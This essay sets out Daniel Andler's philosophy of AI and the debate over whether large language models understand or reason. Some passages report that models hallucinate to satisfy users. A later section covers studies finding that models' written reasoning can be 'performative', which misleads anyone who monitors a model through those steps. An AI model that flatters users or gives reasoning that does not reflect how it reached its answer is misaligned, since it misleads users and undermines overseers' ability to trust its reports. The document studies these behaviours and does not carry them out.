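# Daniel Andler on ChatGPT and large language models

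## Andler's distinction between solving problems and dealing with situations

Daniel Andler (born 1946) is a French philosopher of cognitive science, the interdisciplinary study of the mind. In *Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine* (May 2023), he argued that artificial intelligence (AI) solves problems that people put to it, whereas human intelligence consists mainly in dealing with situations. Six months before the book came out, the American company OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a program that replies to its users in fluent prose. ChatGPT is the best-known large language model (LLM), a system that learns from vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and that its makers then adjust to answer users. Andler has since had to work out how LLMs affect his thesis, which he had formulated before they became famous.

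Andler came to philosophy from mathematics. According to his *Academic CV* (2025), he took his first university post at 21, then went to the University of California, Berkeley, to work on model theory, the branch of logic that studies which structures make a given set of formal sentences true. Hubert Dreyfus had just begun teaching philosophy there. Andler told Florian Forestier, who interviewed him about the book for the *Revue Politique et Parlementaire*, that Dreyfus's seminar showed him how hard it is to prove that a machine cannot think, and that common-sense intuitions were not enough. The seminar led to Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), a critique of AI that drew on phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience. Andler helped with the 1984 French translation. He taught mathematics in and around Paris until 1989, then philosophy, held the Sorbonne's chair in philosophy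 of science from 1999 to 2015, and set up the Department of Cognitive Studies at the École normale supérieure. He also knew some of the people who built AI systems, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of today's neural networks, who was once a doctoral student in the office next door.

### Situations and problems

Andler says most psychologists take intelligence to be the ability to solve problems, which he thinks people do only part of the time. He defines a situation as something that presents itself to a person here and now as a call to act, where acting includes thinking. It does not come with a question to answer, and the person has to organise the context by settling what matters, what to ignore, and whether anything needs doing at all. A situation may later lead to a problem, which is a task that someone has already formulated and that can have a solution. People often formulate problems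 because they expect the solution to show them how best to act, and an AI system can help only once they have done so.

Suppose a man's mother, who lives alone in another town, calls on a Thursday evening. She sounds cheerful but asks twice about a holiday he has already described. Her memory may be failing, the line may be bad, or the television may be distracting her. He remembers that his sister mentioned some unpaid bills. He considers his daughter's match on Saturday and his mother's dislike of fuss, and decides to visit and pretend he was passing through. He can now state a problem, which is to find the cheapest train that leaves after six on Friday and arrives before ten. A timetable program can solve that in a second. But the program played no part in the intelligent step, which was noticing that his mother repeated herself and treating that as a reason to visit.

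One could object that the man should describe the call to a machine and ask what to do. Andler answers this kind of objection in his conversation with Forestier, where the AI specialist asks for the relevant features and offers to model the action. Andler replies that whoever supplies those features has already done the work, because choosing them is what turns a situation into a problem. Dreyfus had drawn the same distinction, and Andler says he has tried to radicalise it. He calls the hope of giving an AI system a sense of situations a category mistake.

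The reply works better against the programs of the 1960s and 1970s, whose programmers wrote the facts and rules by hand, than against neural networks, which learn many of their own features from examples. An image classifier, for instance, can learn to detect whiskers without being told to look for them. If the son gives such a network a recording of the telephone call, he has selected very little. Andler can still say that the son chose to submit the recording, and that people decided during training what would count as a good answer. But that is a claim about who sets the goals, and it needs a different defence from the claim that only people notice what is relevant.

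Andler's distinction rests on his view that intelligence is a norm that applies to behaviour, rather than a process or function in the head. To call someone's behaviour intelligent is to judge the fit between that person and their world. This fit cannot be measured as length can, but the judgement is not purely subjective either. As with judgements about art or conduct, people give reasons and often end up agreeing. A man and his sister, for example, may disagree about whether he overreacted, and they can argue about it sensibly without being able to measure it. In *AI and Human Intelligence*, a review of the Mandarin translation, the sociologist Huang (2026) adds that people also change situations by acting in them, as when a mother who feels watched stops telephoning. Huang compares the idea to ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday life.

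Andler concludes that intelligence in the human sense can belong only to a human being. If that is true by definition, no performance by a machine could count against it. But he told Forestier that all biological beings find themselves in situations, so the distinction that matters for AI is between organisms and machines. In support of it, he says that coupling an AI to a robot would not reproduce the affective, vital bond a person has with their own body. That is a substantive claim, and it needs more support than a definition can provide.

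### The two enigmas

The book's subtitle, *la double énigme*, refers to two puzzles that Andler thinks this view of intelligence can solve. He reserves "enigma" for something between a mystery, which we cannot solve, and a task we clearly can do. His example is a pregnant dolphin that signals to a researcher that the researcher is pregnant too, which she had not known. An enigma requires one explanation that resolves it and another that shows why it seemed so baffling.

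The enigma of artificial intelligence is that the field keeps progressing while its target, a machine equal to human intelligence, never seems to get closer. Andler resolves the enigma by calling the target a chimera, because intelligence is not a definite function that engineers could build into a mechanism. Each advance therefore seems to show that intelligence was not where they had expected to find it. The enigma baffles us because people show intelligence by using particular capacities, and each capacity on its own looks like something a machine could have. We then naturally suppose that a machine with all of them would be intelligent.

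Human intelligence is an enigma because everyone recognises it but nobody can say clearly what it is. Cognitive scientists are explaining depth perception, the retrieval of words and systematic errors of reasoning, but Andler does not expect them to explain intelligence in the same way. In his view, studying the faculties one at a time reveals no trace of intelligence, because it lies in how well a person's conduct meets the situation. Both of his solutions hold that people have mistaken intelligence for a repertoire of specialised faculties.

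Andler signed the introduction that sets all this out on 1 August 2022, four months before ChatGPT was released. The date matters most for the enigma of artificial intelligence, which starts from the observation that the field is not getting closer to its target. Many people stopped believing this in the winter of 2022, but Andler still writes that AI "does not come significantly close" to human intelligence, in the English summary of the book in his CV, which he updated in December 2025.

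### Copies, substitutes and three retreats

In *IA, quo vadis* (2025), a chapter drafted for a collective volume, Andler and the roboticist Mehdi Khamassi argue that people expected the target to get closer because the original project was ambiguous. One aim was a synthetic intelligence, in the chemist's sense of "synthetic". It would have every capacity of human intelligence, just as vitamin C from a factory is the same molecule as vitamin C from an orange and has all the same properties. The other aim was a substitute, or *Ersatz*, as chicory is for coffee. A substitute only has to do the job. It may differ from the original where nobody minds, and it may do better, as chess programs do.

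The founders of AI in the 1950s wanted the synthetic version, and researchers soon began to retreat from it. They first set aside whatever belongs to inner life: consciousness, understanding, emotion, the sense of being the author of one's acts. In doing so they also gave up the true copy, since a system without an inner life could not be a copy of a human mind. The retreat that mattered most in practice was from generality. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had proposed a "General Problem Solver", a single program for a great variety of problems; most of the field settled instead for one program per task. (The contents list of *Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine* has five retreats, the extra two being from independence of human intelligence and from reflection.)

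Andler and Khamassi do not regard any of this as a defeat. Narrow systems worked, some of them superbly. AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, earned some of its creators a Nobel Prize. But such successes could also be mistaken for progress towards the original goal. At the World Policy Conference in November 2023, Andler (2023) traced this confusion to the belief that thinking is nothing more than the capacity to solve problems. If that were true, every newly automated task would be a step towards complete intelligence, and engineers could achieve it by building enough substitutes. Andler's distinction between problems and situations is meant to show that automating more tasks need not lead to complete intelligence.

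### What ChatGPT changed

Around the end of the 1990s, a few researchers revived the abandoned goal of general AI under the name artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle any kind of task rather than one speciality. Most of their colleagues saw it as a fringe utopia or a marketing exercise. In the 2010s, the successes of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, made the idea respectable again. Andler and Khamassi compare ChatGPT's arrival in November 2022 to the punch a winning boxer lands to floor his opponent, which in this case is scepticism about AGI.

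ChatGPT impressed people with its range, although its underlying technology had existed for five years. The same program could write a poem about spring in the style of Dante, plan a first-year course on quantum mechanics and hold a mostly coherent conversation about either, with no visible change of software. Researchers had given up this generality when they settled for one program per task, and it now looked recoverable. These abilities have no bearing on whether the program has an inner life or is a copy of a mind.

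In *Intervista a Daniel Andler*, an interview at the University of Bologna, Andler told Bacaro that he had long thought of AI as reactive. ChatGPT was reactive too, in that it predicted the next word from what it received, but it produced entirely new texts that way. He found something "genuinely new and unexpected" in this and felt he could not dismiss it. He also admitted he was uncomfortable, because the engineering had become so technical and so secret that he felt like a philosopher writing about quantum physics without the mathematics.

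ChatGPT appeared while Andler was writing his 2023 book, and Bacaro asked him about the sections he added in response. The contents list places the architecture behind LLMs, their sudden arrival, and the strengths and weaknesses of generative AI on pages 152 to 176, in the half of the book on the history of the field. The discussion of problems and situations comes a hundred pages later. The book thus treats ChatGPT as the latest development in that history, and Andler did not improvise his thesis in response to it. His CV lists a revised and enlarged paperback for September 2026, but does not describe the additions. It also lists translations into Italian, Arabic and Mandarin.

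In a conference talk in November 2023, Andler responded to people who thought ChatGPT had brought AGI within a few years' reach. He granted that generative AI made this more plausible, but said the prediction rested on two assumptions. The first was that AI would keep succeeding until it could solve every type of problem the human mind can solve, and the second was that it would then have reached human-level intelligence. He thought the first was less improbable than the second, which he called completely empty because he could not see how AI as researchers now conceive it could do anything except solve problems. This objection would therefore stand even if AI came to solve more types of problems than he expected. His joint chapter with Khamassi attributes to Andler alone the conclusion that human and artificial intelligence are incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be measured on a single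 scale.

### How a language model is built

Andler's account of how large language models work is brief and mostly standard. Developers first train a network on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. Nobody could label all those words by hand, since a word can play too many roles, so the text itself supplies the correct answers. As he explained to Forestier, the model predicts a hidden word or the next word, is given the right one, and corrects itself slightly. The network is a transformer, a design from 2017 whose "self-attention" mechanism relates each word to others in the sequence, including distant ones. During training, the model builds a statistical representation of the text.

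Human operators then steer the model by reinforcement. They usually compare alternative answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Andler and Khamassi call this *dressage*, the training of an animal, and cite Pavlov. Skinner would be the better reference, because the model is rewarded for its own output, whereas Pavlov's dogs learned that one event signals another. Andler noted in the interview that this stage uses relatively few cases yet improves the whole system considerably, which surprised even the researchers.

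Andler and Khamassi add two qualifications to this criticism. First, an LLM is more than a store of memorised texts. It can retrieve isolated facts and even reconstruct whole documents from the web, but that falls far short of explaining what it can do. Second, nobody can completely explain its abilities, including the people who devised the method and those who build the models. They found by experiment that the method works, and they look for improvements the same way.

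Andler made the point about ignorance before ChatGPT. In the 2022 introduction, Andler contrasted the behaviour of computers with Vico's principle that we know what we make, because programmers write every line of a program and must still run it to find out what it does. The gap between making and knowing is much wider with LLMs, which creates a problem for a common argument against them. "It only predicts the next word" accurately describes the first stage of training, but it does not explain what the network had to develop internally to predict so well. Without further evidence, it therefore cannot show that the model understands nothing.

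## What fluent text and odd errors show about understanding

How developers train a language model does not settle whether it understands anything, so Andler also looks at what models write. Andler and Khamassi credit models with the range and coherence that made ChatGPT famous. They note that models can also handle images and sound, and can draw on earlier exchanges with the same user, who then feels treated as a particular person. They write that all this unquestionably evokes the beginnings of real intelligence. They chose the word "evokes" because they also think we cannot know for certain whether a model's behaviour shows a real capacity or only imitates one.

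Andler has two separate reasons for doubting that models understand. The first is conceptual. In the Renaissance Numérique interview *Artificial intelligence and human intelligence, with Daniel Andler* (2024), he grouped understanding with consciousness, emotion and autonomy, as concepts that apply when a human being lives through a situation and not when an AI system solves a problem. On that view, better answers would not show that a model understands. He was less firm about whether a machine can think or be conscious, answering "yes and no" and doubting that anyone could decide. His second reason is that models make errors, and this evidence can change as they improve.

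### Second-hand facts

According to Andler and Khamassi, a model like ChatGPT plainly has no direct relation to facts or to truth. It recombines what people have written about the world, and some of those people are confused, ill-informed or dishonest. The growing mass of AI-generated text on the web makes the problem worse. The best-known symptom is the hallucination, an invention that a model presents as fact. ChatGPT may credit a well-known author with a book that they could have written but didn't, and supply the publisher, page count and date. Andler and Khamassi add that developers make hallucinations more frequent by building in a tendency to satisfy the user. The model then gives a plausible answer when it should respond that it has none.

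Having facts second-hand cannot be the whole objection, though, since people know their own date of birth only because somebody told them. But people also have some first-hand experience of the world, against which they can check what they hear. The question is how far a system that learns from text can make up for lacking that experience.

Thibaut Giraud, known to French YouTube viewers as "Monsieur Phi", argues in *La Parole aux machines* (2025) that models build an internal representation of what their texts are about, and that critics who call them "stochastic parrots" miss this. In *Robots parleurs*, a review of the book, Anselin describes one of Giraud's main pieces of evidence. Researchers studied a model trained on chess games in standard notation, which lists only the moves. They found artificial neurons whose activity varied according to whether a piece stood on a particular square.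 When they forced those neurons to a different value, the model's next moves changed in a way that made sense if the piece were gone. This shows that the model was using the representation to choose its moves.

This is good evidence that a model can do more than shuffle phrases, but weaker evidence about how well it understands everyday life. A list of chess moves fixes the position of every piece, so the text contains everything a system needs to reconstruct the board. Nobody has described the rest of the world so completely, and people seldom mention what they find obvious.

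### Shirts, Laura and the table

Andler and Khamassi report that ChatGPT, asked how long thirty shirts take to dry in the sun if five take five hours, answered thirty hours. That would be right if the shirts had to dry one after another. Anyone who has hung out washing knows that they dry side by side, so the answer is still five hours if there is room on the line. The mistake suggests that the model responded to the form of the question, which resembles a school exercise in proportion, without connecting it to washing.

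Andler and Khamassi take another example from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who asked ChatGPT to name the only daughter of Laura's mother. ChatGPT replied, in substance, that it did not know. Experience of the world would not have helped, because the question contains its own answer. The model failed to combine two facts it had just been given.

Both answers are old. Floridi's example dates from 2023, and Andler and Khamassi do not say which version of ChatGPT got the shirts wrong. In October 2025 they still used both examples to show that ChatGPT makes massive errors on elementary problems. They also cited an average LLM error rate of around 20%, but warned that it varies enormously by model, field and task.

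Their remaining example is about the body. Could a man who is 1.90 metres tall and weighs 120 kilos carry a solid wooden table for eight on his own, with a pot holding ten litres of water on top? To answer, one has to estimate the effort involved and know that even a very strong man cannot hold a long object by the middle and keep it level. The pot will spill unless two people carry the table, one at each end. Psychologists call this sort of knowledge intuitive physics. Andler and Khamassi think a system can learn it only by acting on things and observing what happens, although it need not try everything. Most children have tried to lift a car, for example, and can infer that they couldn't lift an aeroplane either.

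Andler and Khamassi report no answer from ChatGPT to this question, so the table example illustrates their claim about learning but is not evidence for it. The claim also faces a difficulty, because they explain in a sentence or two of ordinary French why the table needs two people, and a model that had learned from such sentences could answer correctly without having lifted anything. They could reply that a model gets this knowledge from text one case at a time, with gaps, rather than all at once as people do from having a body. If so, models should keep making mistakes about familiar objects whenever the case is slightly new.

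### Hard problems and easy ones

A few silly answers prove little, since everyone gives some. Andler and Khamassi put more weight on the pattern. If Anna solves a problem that Ben cannot, we say she showed more intelligence on that occasion, and we expect her to beat him on similar problems. If she does better across a wide range of tasks, we expect her to do better at almost anything. Medical schools rely on this reasoning to select students. When people doubt that an entrance exam picks out good doctors, the usual response is to change the exam and keep the method.

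The method rests on what Andler and Khamassi call a folk theory of intelligence, which comes from common experience and has no serious competitor. The theory implies that, leaving aside stress, inattention and trick questions, nobody regularly succeeds at very hard tasks and regularly fails at very easy ones. According to Andler and Khamassi, language models do both. They solve very difficult mathematical problems and outscore most candidates for advanced professional qualifications, but also make blunders that would suggest a cognitive disability in a person. So when a new model beats its predecessor on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), we cannot assume that it will also do better on untested tasks, an assumption that seems natural only because of our long experience of people.

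The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay on this unevenness, gives some reasons why the assumption fails. People who set exams for humans assume that candidates have not memorised thousands of books. Programs can also get right answers for the wrong reasons. One network classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately, but it relied partly on whether the picture contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions. Irrelevant details can also make programs perform worse. Researchers at Apple used a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are rather small. The small ones still count, so the total is 190. All the models the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse when such details were added to problems.

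All this shows that success on one task is poor evidence of ability on another, but not that a model fails to understand the tasks it succeeds at. The argument also depends on how often good models still fail at easy things. Andler and Khamassi say this happens regularly, but the average error rate they give, 20%, does not separate easy questions from hard ones. According to The Yale Review, accuracy alone also does not show whether a model could handle the same questions slightly reworded, and several studies have found that models handle such changes badly.

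This brittleness supports Andler's doubts. Someone who understands the question about Laura will answer it correctly however often we ask, even if we change her name to Sophie. But random slips could also make a model look inconsistent. A model that is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, has only a 77% chance of answering correctly five times in a row. To distinguish slips from gaps in understanding, we would need to know whether the failures cluster on particular questions and how consistent people are on the same questions.

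### Whether a mind has to be reliable

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) accept that models make strange mistakes but deny that this counts against their having minds. They start from what they regard as a simple observation, that ChatGPT understands and answers when you ask it for the capital of France. They then argue that one mental feature brings others with it. On their account, anything that understands English questions knows what English words mean, and anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows, and therefore believes, things about it. Answering is also an action, which involves intentions and therefore goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with humans, though they set aside the question of consciousness.

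Cappelen and Dever think it is a fallacy to infer from poor performance that a capacity is missing. Eight-year-olds contradict themselves, make things up and walk away in the middle of a conversation, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. Humans also share some of the models' odd failures. GPT-4 could usually name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but was much worse at saying who Mary Lee Pfeiffer was. It answered 79% of questions of the first type correctly and 33% of the second. People, too, find some facts easier to recall in one direction than in the other. Later models may also overcome earlier failures. An early model produced workable plans for rearranging coloured blocks only 1% of the time, against 78% for humans, but Cappelen and Dever found its successor substantially better in informal trials.

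Cappelen and Dever also discuss a hallucination. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 for the record for crossing the English Channel on foot, it said that a Dave Yeates had walked across in 1975 in about five hours. When they then asked whether such a crossing was possible, it explained why not. They suggest that the model may have a powerful compulsion to do what people ask, which drives it to nonsense when a question has no correct answer. Andler and Khamassi blame hallucinations partly on almost the same trait, but only Cappelen and Dever treat it as part of a character.

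Cappelen and Dever reply to the argument from uneven performance with an optical illusion. The inside of a hollow mask looks like an ordinary face bulging towards us, because human vision developed in a world of mostly convex objects. We attribute the mistake to abnormal conditions rather than concluding that people cannot see. For a language model, normal conditions may depend on its training, so a question that is easy for us could mislead it as the mask misleads us. Cappelen and Dever tested ChatGPT with the puzzle of the farmer who has to ferry a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain across a river, one at a time. When they said that the boat could hold everything, ChatGPT still gave the well-known series of crossings. When they told it to read carefully and not assume that it knew the puzzle, it put everything in the boat. The question about the shirts may be a similar case, since it looks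 so much like an exercise in proportion.

This is convincing in the farmer's case, because Cappelen and Dever could identify what had misled the model and correct it. It is less convincing as a general defence, because if every failure on an easy question is a sign of abnormal conditions, no failure can count against the model. Cappelen and Dever do not claim that they can always find such an excuse.

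The uneven performance of models is also a problem for the rest of Cappelen and Dever's argument. In humans, understanding, knowledge, intentions and goals go together. But people who succeed at hard tasks also succeed at easy ones, while models can succeed at hard tasks and fail at easy ones. If one human regularity fails for models, someone needs to show that the others hold. Cappelen and Dever could answer that some of their connections follow from what the words mean, since it is hard to see how anything could know that Paris is the capital of France without believing it. The step from answering questions to having intentions is less secure, and they decline to base it on any particular theory of the mind.

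Andler has more in common with Cappelen and Dever than their conclusions suggest. He treats intelligence as a norm for judging behaviour, and they say their answers do not depend on ChatGPT's inner workings. Andler and Khamassi even allow that LLMs may be a form of "strange intelligence", one that could far surpass today's systems without ever resembling human intelligence. The disagreement is about the first step. Cappelen and Dever treat it as an observation that ChatGPT understood the question. Andler thinks understanding belongs to someone in a situation, which he described to Renaissance Numérique as centred on a person who has something at stake. No error rate could settle this disagreement, so the shirt and Laura examples matter less to Andler's own position than their place in the joint chapter suggests.

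Giraud disagrees with Andler on different grounds. Anselin describes him as a functionalist, someone who defines a mental state by its causes and effects, whatever the system is made of. Giraud therefore rejects John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. Searle meant to show that a machine could converse without understanding. Giraud replies that the man is only a component, and that it would make sense to credit the whole room with understanding Chinese. Andler could concede this about language and still say that the room is not in a situation, because nothing matters to it. But Giraud does not go as far as Cappelen and Dever. He calls LLMs simulators rather than agents because they have no intentions of their own.

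Giraud also accuses some defenders of human uniqueness of changing their argument. They declare that a machine will never do some task, and when one does, they fall back on a difference that nobody can describe. Andler had set out his idea of situations before ChatGPT existed, so he did not fall back on it in this way. But he and Khamassi did offer elementary blunders as evidence. If he now dropped that evidence because models have improved, but kept the conclusion it supported, Giraud's complaint would apply to him.

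### What people can learn about themselves

In the introduction to his 2023 book, Andler described AI as the philosophy of knowledge pursued by other means, and said that both its failures and its successes give us material for thinking about human intelligence. Common sense is an example, since nobody thinks of knowing how shirts dry as an accomplishment, and that knowledge became noticeable only when a machine got it wrong. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, raised the problem of giving machines common sense in 1959, and Andler and Khamassi consider it unsolved. Andler told Bacaro that common sense is very closely related to his notion of a situation, and that he hopes to work out how. The shirts suggest one connection, because a person standing at a washing line can see that the space left on it is what matters, while someone who has only the sentence sees two numbers and a familiar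 type of question.

Andler and Khamassi also think that fluent programs encourage a mistake about people. The debate over AI is mostly about language models, as though intelligence lay mainly in what we put into words, and perception and movement were secondary. They call this a serious error, which cognitive scientists also made for a long time. The essay in The Yale Review is sceptical about LLMs, but it grants that language captures an enormous amount of information about the physical and social worlds, at least at the scale on which developers now train models. If that is right, people have put more of their everyday knowledge into writing than the example of the table suggests.

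Neural networks may also help scientists study the brain. Andler told Bacaro about the researcher Nancy Kanwisher, who has pointed out that deep networks turn crude representations into more sophisticated ones in stages, much as the visual cortex does. Scientists can investigate mechanisms in a network that, for ethical and technical reasons, they cannot study directly in a human brain. Andler took this seriously, though he said there was still a lot of wishful thinking about what AI and cognitive science could offer each other. Kanwisher's comparison concerns vision, so it does not show whether people produce sentences in anything like the way an LLM does.

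Fluency also affects whom people trust. Andler told Renaissance Numérique that he agreed with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who compared fake people to counterfeit money and wanted the makers of fake people imprisoned. We trust other people for much the same reasons we trust money, and enough forgeries would destroy that trust.

He was equally worried about students who ask ChatGPT for a first draft and then rework it. He thinks people learn to think by writing the first draft, and that students who skip it lose the ability through disuse, though they may feel they are doing the intelligent part themselves. If that is right, people often form a thought by writing it down, and teachers could once treat a coherent essay as a sign that the student had done so. Andler wants schools to teach what he calls "educational bilingualism", the ability to work equally well with and without these tools.

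## Whether language models reason and cope with new problems

A moment's reasoning would prevent many of the blunders described so far, and developers have tried to make models do that reasoning. They build a reasoning model by training an LLM further to work through intermediate steps before it answers. According to Andler and Khamassi, such a model can divide a problem into smaller ones, show the steps that lead to its answer, spend longer on hard questions, and check and correct its work. They date the ideas behind it to 2022 and point out that it is still an LLM, with extra training or added modules.

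Much of the extra training is trial and error on questions whose answers a computer can check. The model writes out an attempt, a program marks the final answer, and the developers adjust the model to make successful attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 largely this way. Because the reward depends mainly on the final answer, the training favours steps that help the model reach it, but doesn't guarantee that the model reached its answer through the steps it wrote out.

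Andler and Khamassi accept that reasoning models avoid many of the traps that caught earlier models, but they raise three objections. The models have improved only in some respects and still have serious weaknesses. The reasoning the models write out may not be how they reach the answer. And if the models only imitate reasoning, they are no guarantee that AI will keep progressing.

### Collapse on harder puzzles

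For the claim about narration, Andler and Khamassi cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. The Apple team tested models on four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 and eight take 255. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks, and ferrying actors and their agents across a river without leaving any actor with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there.

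The researchers compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, usually over 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On easy puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, but on hard puzzles both kinds scored almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, scores collapsed at around eight disks. As the reasoning models approached that point they began to write less, although they had plenty of room to write more. They failed at about the same point even when the researchers gave them a correct procedure and they only had to carry it out.

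Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment largely drafted by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, attributed the models' failures to flaws in the tests. The river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the researchers had marked models down for not solving an unsolvable puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen argued, models stopped because the list of moves was getting too long, and their output sometimes stated this. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded. But Lawsen ran few trials, and the program is a textbook exercise that was probably in the models' training data. After Lawsen corrected an error in an earlier draft, the figures showed that the models had room to list the moves for 12 or 13 disks, well beyond the point where they failed.

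In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and noted that models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, too early for the length of the list to explain it. The experiments in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also gave models enough room to finish, and lack of space was not the main obstacle there either.

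Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when asked for only a few moves at a time, the model struggled with about eight disks or more. Two copies working together did worse, often moving the same disks back and forth endlessly. But when the researchers used only river puzzles that have a solution, the model reliably got a hundred pairs across in a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

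The failures were therefore real in the models of 2025, though less sweeping than they first appeared, and they support the objection about remaining weaknesses. They are little evidence about narration, because someone who loses track of eight disks may have reasoned well about five. Success rates can also collapse without a change of method. A solver that gets each move right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 8% of the time with eight, and almost never with ten. The models' actual errors were less regular. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over a hundred correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before the fiftieth with twelve, so it was probably not applying one method consistently.

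One of Apple's results counts against the narration claim. At medium difficulty, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better when it wrote out its reasoning, which would be odd if the writing played no part in the answer. But the extra text might have helped for some reason unrelated to its content, so researchers have to examine the steps themselves to find out whether the content mattered.

### Whether the written steps produce the answer

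*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative study of this. The researchers interrupted two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, at successive points in their written reasoning and tried to predict the final answer. One method used a probe, a small program trained to read the answer from the model's internal activity. Another made the model answer immediately. For comparison, a second LLM read the text so far and judged whether the model had settled on an answer. If the probe could find the answer long before the second LLM could, the researchers called the text in between "performative".

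The researchers used two multiple-choice exams. One covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while the other has graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics that take several steps to answer. On the recall exam, the probe could often identify R1's answer almost from the start, and the reader could do so only later. On the science exam, the probe and the reader both began near chance and improved together. For R1, the difference between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on the recall exam and 0.012 on the science exam. The contrast between exams was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

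One question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe was over 90% confident of R1's answer before R1 had written a word, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Another question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. R1 first favoured the Python 2 answer, then noted the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. On the recall exam, R1 changed course or expressed second thoughts about half as often per step when the probe was confident throughout. These moments therefore seem to reflect real uncertainty, although the researchers could not tell whether the written change usually came before or after the internal one.

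A probe can show that an answer is already present, but not whether the model uses the steps it then writes. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested this by intervening inside a small model, Qwen3-4B. They gave it a list of facts about invented names and asked it to follow a chain of two to six links, writing down each one. They then replaced the internal activity at one written step with activity from a run in which that step had a different result. In 77% of cases the final answer changed to the one the substituted step implied, against 11% when they made the substitution at a random place. Changing the underlying fact in the question had the same effect only 83% of the time, so the written steps had nearly all the influence they could have had. In a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, replacing a step changed the answer this way in 68% of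 cases with two links but only 30% with six.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found the opposite trend by a cruder method. They inserted an error into a step, cut off the rest and made the model continue. Google's Gemma-2-9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 4% of cases on school arithmetic, 22% on general knowledge and 41% on hard reasoning tasks. They conclude that written steps are decorative when a task is easy for the model and start to affect the answer as tasks get harder. But a model that ignores a planted mistake still has the question and the earlier steps to work from, and a person who ignored the mistake in that situation would be reasoning well. The arithmetic result is therefore weaker evidence that the written steps are empty narration than R1's performance on recall questions is.

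Together, the studies contradict the general claim that models only narrate reasoning, because on some questions the answer depends on the text the model writes. Even when the answer doesn't depend on the text, the model might have reasoned internally before writing anything. People, too, often know an answer at once and construct the explanation afterwards.

Andler and Khamassi also worry that if models can make us believe they reasoned their way to an answer, they might mislead us about other things. The evidence supports this worry, at least for easy questions. Boppana and colleagues suggest that training rewards correct answers but does not reward a model for disclosing early that it has one, and they do not think the models intend to deceive. But anyone who relies on the written steps to monitor a model will still be misled.

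### The action that endangers a life

Later in their chapter, Andler and Khamassi imagine someone asking an LLM to choose between two actions, one of which might kill a person. Even a very good model will sometimes choose the dangerous one, they write, because its answers are probabilistic. If it could reason, it would conclude that the action breaks the rule against killing and would never choose it. They think such failures reflect a lack of any real capacity to reason, though they mention that other researchers disagree about the newest models.

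This argument assumes that a system which reasons never breaks a rule it has been given, but people often do. A doctor who knows the maximum dose of a drug, and could explain the reason for it, may still write down ten times as much at the end of a night shift. Andler and Khamassi say that a person who gets a problem wrong has either made a mistake in reasoning or not reasoned at all. If reasoning can go wrong in people, an occasional wrong choice cannot prove that a model does not reason. Perfect obedience would not prove that it does, either, since a simple filter could block every forbidden action on a list.

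Chance is also a poor explanation of the failures. An LLM assigns probabilities to possible next words and usually picks among the likely ones at random, but its operators can make it take the most probable word every time. When Shojaee and colleagues did this with R1, its accuracy still collapsed on all their puzzles. With eight disks, it failed every time, whereas it had succeeded in 18% of attempts with random choice.

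Designers can also reduce unreliability by running a model several times and taking the majority answer. If a model picks the dangerous action 1% of the time, and its errors are independent, the majority of three attempts will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of LLMs that completed a task of over a million steps without a mistake, even though single models generally failed at the Tower of Hanoi beyond five or six disks. Repetition helps less when a model has misunderstood the case, because it may then make the same mistake every time.

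Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, object to arguments of this kind. They mockingly call it "Justaism" when critics dismiss LLMs as "just" next-word predictors, or "just" machines, without saying which capacity LLMs lack or showing that they lack it. They point out that evolution selected humans for having descendants, but nobody concludes that we are "just next-child producers" and cannot think. They ask critics to specify which capacity they mean and to hold humans to the same standard.

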